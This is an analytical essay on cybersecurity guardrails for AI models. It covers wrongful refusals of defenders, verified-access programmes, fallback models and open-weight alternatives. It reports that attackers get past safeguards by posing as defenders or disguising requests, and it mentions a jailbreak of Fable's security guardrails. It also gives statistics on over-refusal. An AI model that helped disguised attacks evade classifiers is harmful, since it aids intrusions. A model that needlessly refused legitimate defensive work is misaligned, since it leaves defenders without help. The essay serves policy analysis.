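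The attacker in the breach was unrestricted only because OpenAI had removed the restrictions for a test. People have also cited the breach as proof that attackers use unrestricted models while defenders can't, but it doesn't show how easily a criminal could get an equally capable model without restrictions.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than weapons chemistry

Very few people have a good reason to ask for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, so a filter can refuse every such request and block few legitimate users. In computer security, though, legitimate users and criminals often need the same thing. A programmer who wants to check that a patch works needs an exploit to test it with, and the same exploit works against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

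Let $x$ be the text of a request, $A$ the event that it comes from an attacker, and $D$ the event that it comes from a defender. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(D\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid D)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(D)}.$$

The first fraction on the right measures how strongly a request's wording indicates whether an attacker or a defender sent it. If both would write the same request equally often, the fraction is 1, and the text doesn't help the filter tell them apart. A larger or better-trained detector can't fix this because the missing information isn't in the text. Talos found that attackers also claim to have permission, so such claims don't supply the missing information either.

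The operator can still decide that a request is too dangerous to answer for anyone, or look for evidence outside the text, such as the user's identity. Most of the remedies below do one or the other.

### Measuring wrongful refusals

Rates of wrongful refusal vary widely. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 4.7% in SecureBio's biology test, while Anthropic's 2025 classifiers flagged 26% of very difficult chemistry questions.

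These rates are for single requests, but a specialist usually needs a series of answers. If a guardrail refuses 4.7% of harmless requests and the refusals are independent, a job that takes ten requests has a 38% chance of at least one refusal. At 1%, the rate for OpenAI's previous model in the same test, the chance is about 10%. In practice refusals cluster, so some jobs will meet no refusals and others will be nearly impossible.

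The average refusal rate over all traffic can completely hide a filter's effect on a small group of legitimate users. If one exchange in 10,000 comes from somebody analysing malicious software, and the filter refuses every one of them, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, even though the service has become useless to those people.

Benchmark averages have the same problem. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* compares Fable with Mythos, a model Anthropic offers to fewer customers, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88%, which the newsletter interprets as a small loss in performance from Fable's safeguards. But the same gap would appear if Fable failed every security task and matched Mythos on everything else, even if security tasks made up only about 4% of the benchmark.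 The gap could also have other causes, such as chance variation between runs.

A more useful test would give the guarded model jobs that real security teams have already finished, such as analyzing old incident logs, and count how many it can complete. Testers should run the same jobs without the guardrail, to separate refusals from lack of ability. They should also record when a weaker model answered, because a service could cut its refusal rate to zero by sending every difficult request to a model that can't handle it.

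### Verified access

OpenAI introduced its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. Applicants prove their identity and describe their work, and approved users get models that refuse less. OpenAI lists these terms for two of its levels:

| Level | Models | Examples of permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; standard safeguards on Astra; no specialised security models | Malware analysis, incident response, code review, checking patches |
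| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval; fewer refusals on general models, including Astra | Authorised penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), red-teaming, testing exploits |

Hugging Face's log analysis would fall under the first level. A responder there gets fewer refusals, but not from Astra, OpenAI's flagship.

The specialised models aren't necessarily more skilled. When OpenAI released an earlier one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, it said it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* (2026). OpenAI appears more cautious about the latest, GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first, because of concern that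 it could strengthen attacks.

An identity check adds evidence to the formula that the text lacks. If one applicant in 1,000 is an attacker, and the check passes 90% of defenders and 5% of attackers, only about one in 18,000 of those who pass is an attacker. However, a tenth of the defenders lose access, and the few attackers who pass get a more helpful model than they had before.

Some defenders are more likely than others to end up in that tenth. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which seems to favour established organisations over a lone researcher or a student. OpenAI's April plans, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*, mentioned governments in "the US and its allies", so defenders in other countries may have to wait. NATO has already used up to 300 billion tokens a month,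 according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The April plans did include small hospitals, school districts and water utilities. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in credits to defenders who can't afford Daybreak, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (2026).

Privacy needs can also limit defenders' access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) explains that OpenAI may limit the permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't retain, or who reach the models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they are doing. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but a company responding to a breach may be reluctant to let an outsider keep logs full of its passwords. Hugging Face saw keeping the logs on its own machines as an advantage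 of using GLM-5.2.

An impostor could submit a false identity or take over a verified user's account, and an approved user might exceed their permissions. A penetration tester's real identity and plausible job don't prove that the owner of a particular system has agreed to an attack on it. OpenAI allows only lawful, authorised work, but its *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's checks won't prevent all misuse. The operator therefore still needs to monitor trusted accounts. It could also ask for proof that the user controls the target, at least before the most dangerous work.

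Anthropic gave a smaller group access to Mythos. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, reports that Anthropic was releasing the model through Project Glasswing, a tightly controlled consortium, while OpenAI was opening its programme to vetted agencies at every level of government. OpenAI's head of national security policy told Gold that the company shouldn't be the only one deciding who gets access, although OpenAI still approves each application itself. A small consortium is easier to supervise and gives impostors fewer accounts to steal, but it leaves out nearly everyone with a network to defend.

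### Weaker models and narrower rules

Claude Fable 5 falls back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 for security requests, and users don't have to apply for this. Everyone is treated the same, so a hospital's security team gets no better help than an anonymous user.

The fallback helps defenders only if the older model accepts their legitimate requests. If that model is also strict, it may refuse them too. Hugging Face's team got refusals from Opus as well as Fable, which casts some doubt on how much a fallback would help.

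An attacker can accept the older model's help, which may be enough for routine jobs, or disguise the request so that the classifier doesn't recognise it as security work. The US government was worried about disguised requests. In June 2026, it used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak that got past Fable's security guardrails, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

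A guardrail blocks fewer legitimate users when its policy forbids less. Claude Opus 5 lets anyone search source code for flaws but blocks the same search in compiled programs. Developers usually have their own source code, so most can now check their work without triggering the guardrail. Malware analysts benefit much less because the malware they study is usually compiled. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber the ability to analyse compiled programs so that it could help with malware analysis, but only for vetted users.

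However, distinguishing source code from compiled programs doesn't separate defenders from attackers. Much important software is open source, so attackers can search it for flaws as freely as its maintainers can. Anthropic's rule seems to rest on a judgment that defenders gain more than attackers from searching source code. This is plausible where maintainers fix flaws quickly, but less so for software that nobody maintains.

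The two companies' methods could work well together. A narrow policy would let most people do ordinary security work without proving who they are, and verified access would cover the smaller number who need what the policy still forbids.

### Appeals and a model of one's own

A user whose request is wrongly refused can also appeal for an exception. Appeals help when the problem recurs, as when a university laboratory's questions keep setting off the filter, because one successful appeal can prevent months of refusals. The operator can also use appeals to identify harmless requests that belong in its training data.

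Trusted-access programmes are much less useful in an emergency. OpenAI reviews each request before granting access. Hugging Face's acceptance into the programme became public five days after its own report, by which time it had already reconstructed the attack. An operator could set up an emergency desk that grants access for a few days at a time, but its staff would have to judge strangers under pressure, and an impostor can invent an emergency. Logs of an attack are weak evidence that the requester is the victim, since the attacker may have them too.

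Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS, argues that companies should not treat an exception process as their fallback. He recommends that they instead test an open-weight model with good security skills before they need it. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the breach and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm, but Hugging Face gives the same advice.

The test should use old incidents with known answers to check that the model neither refuses the work nor invents events. It should also include misleading evidence. Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its team couldn't tell scattered benchmark code from real malware.

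Defenders who run a downloadable model on their own machines don't need anyone's approval to use it, and no provider can suspend their account partway through the work. The main obstacles are hardware and staff, which many small organisations lack. Attackers have no need to pose as defenders, because anyone can download the model. The defender can still put a guardrail around it. During an incident, this guardrail might allow unlimited malware analysis but stop the model from running the code it examines or sending files out of the network.

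### Do guardrails disarm defenders?

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who already use AI agents and ignore guardrails. He said open models are the quickest way to provide those capabilities. His company's business depends on open models, but others have made similar arguments. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage", which will grow as open models improve. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble.

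The opposing argument is that looser guardrails would also help attackers, especially those who pose as defenders. CNA notes that attackers in recent breaches persuaded models that they were doing defensive work. Hugging Face itself says that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The breach also shows what capable models can do with reduced safeguards. OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe, although independent confirmation would be better.

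Much of the disagreement depends on how good the freely available alternative is at a given task. Sacks's argument is strong for tasks the alternative can do. GLM-5.2, for example, could evidently analyse attack logs, so blocking that task in an American model slowed Hugging Face down and probably denied attackers very little.

This argument is weaker for tasks that only the best models can do. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but both had already been overtaken by July. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. If open models can't yet do this as well, guardrails on stronger models can still keep that ability from attackers.

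This advantage may not last long. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to give defenders advanced AI before attackers can easily get it. If that is right, slow approval wastes time that defenders could have spent fixing flaws. OpenAI says its tool Codex Security had helped fix more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities by April 2026. That suggests a real benefit, though nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

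The best policy for a hosted model therefore depends on the task and will change over time. Where an open model does a job about as well, refusing it mainly inconveniences honest users, and the operator should probably allow it. Where the hosted model is clearly better and the job is dangerous, limiting access to verified users seems better than refusing everyone or trusting everyone. Operators should repeat the comparison whenever a strong open model appears, and defenders who can't wait for a decision should have their own model ready.
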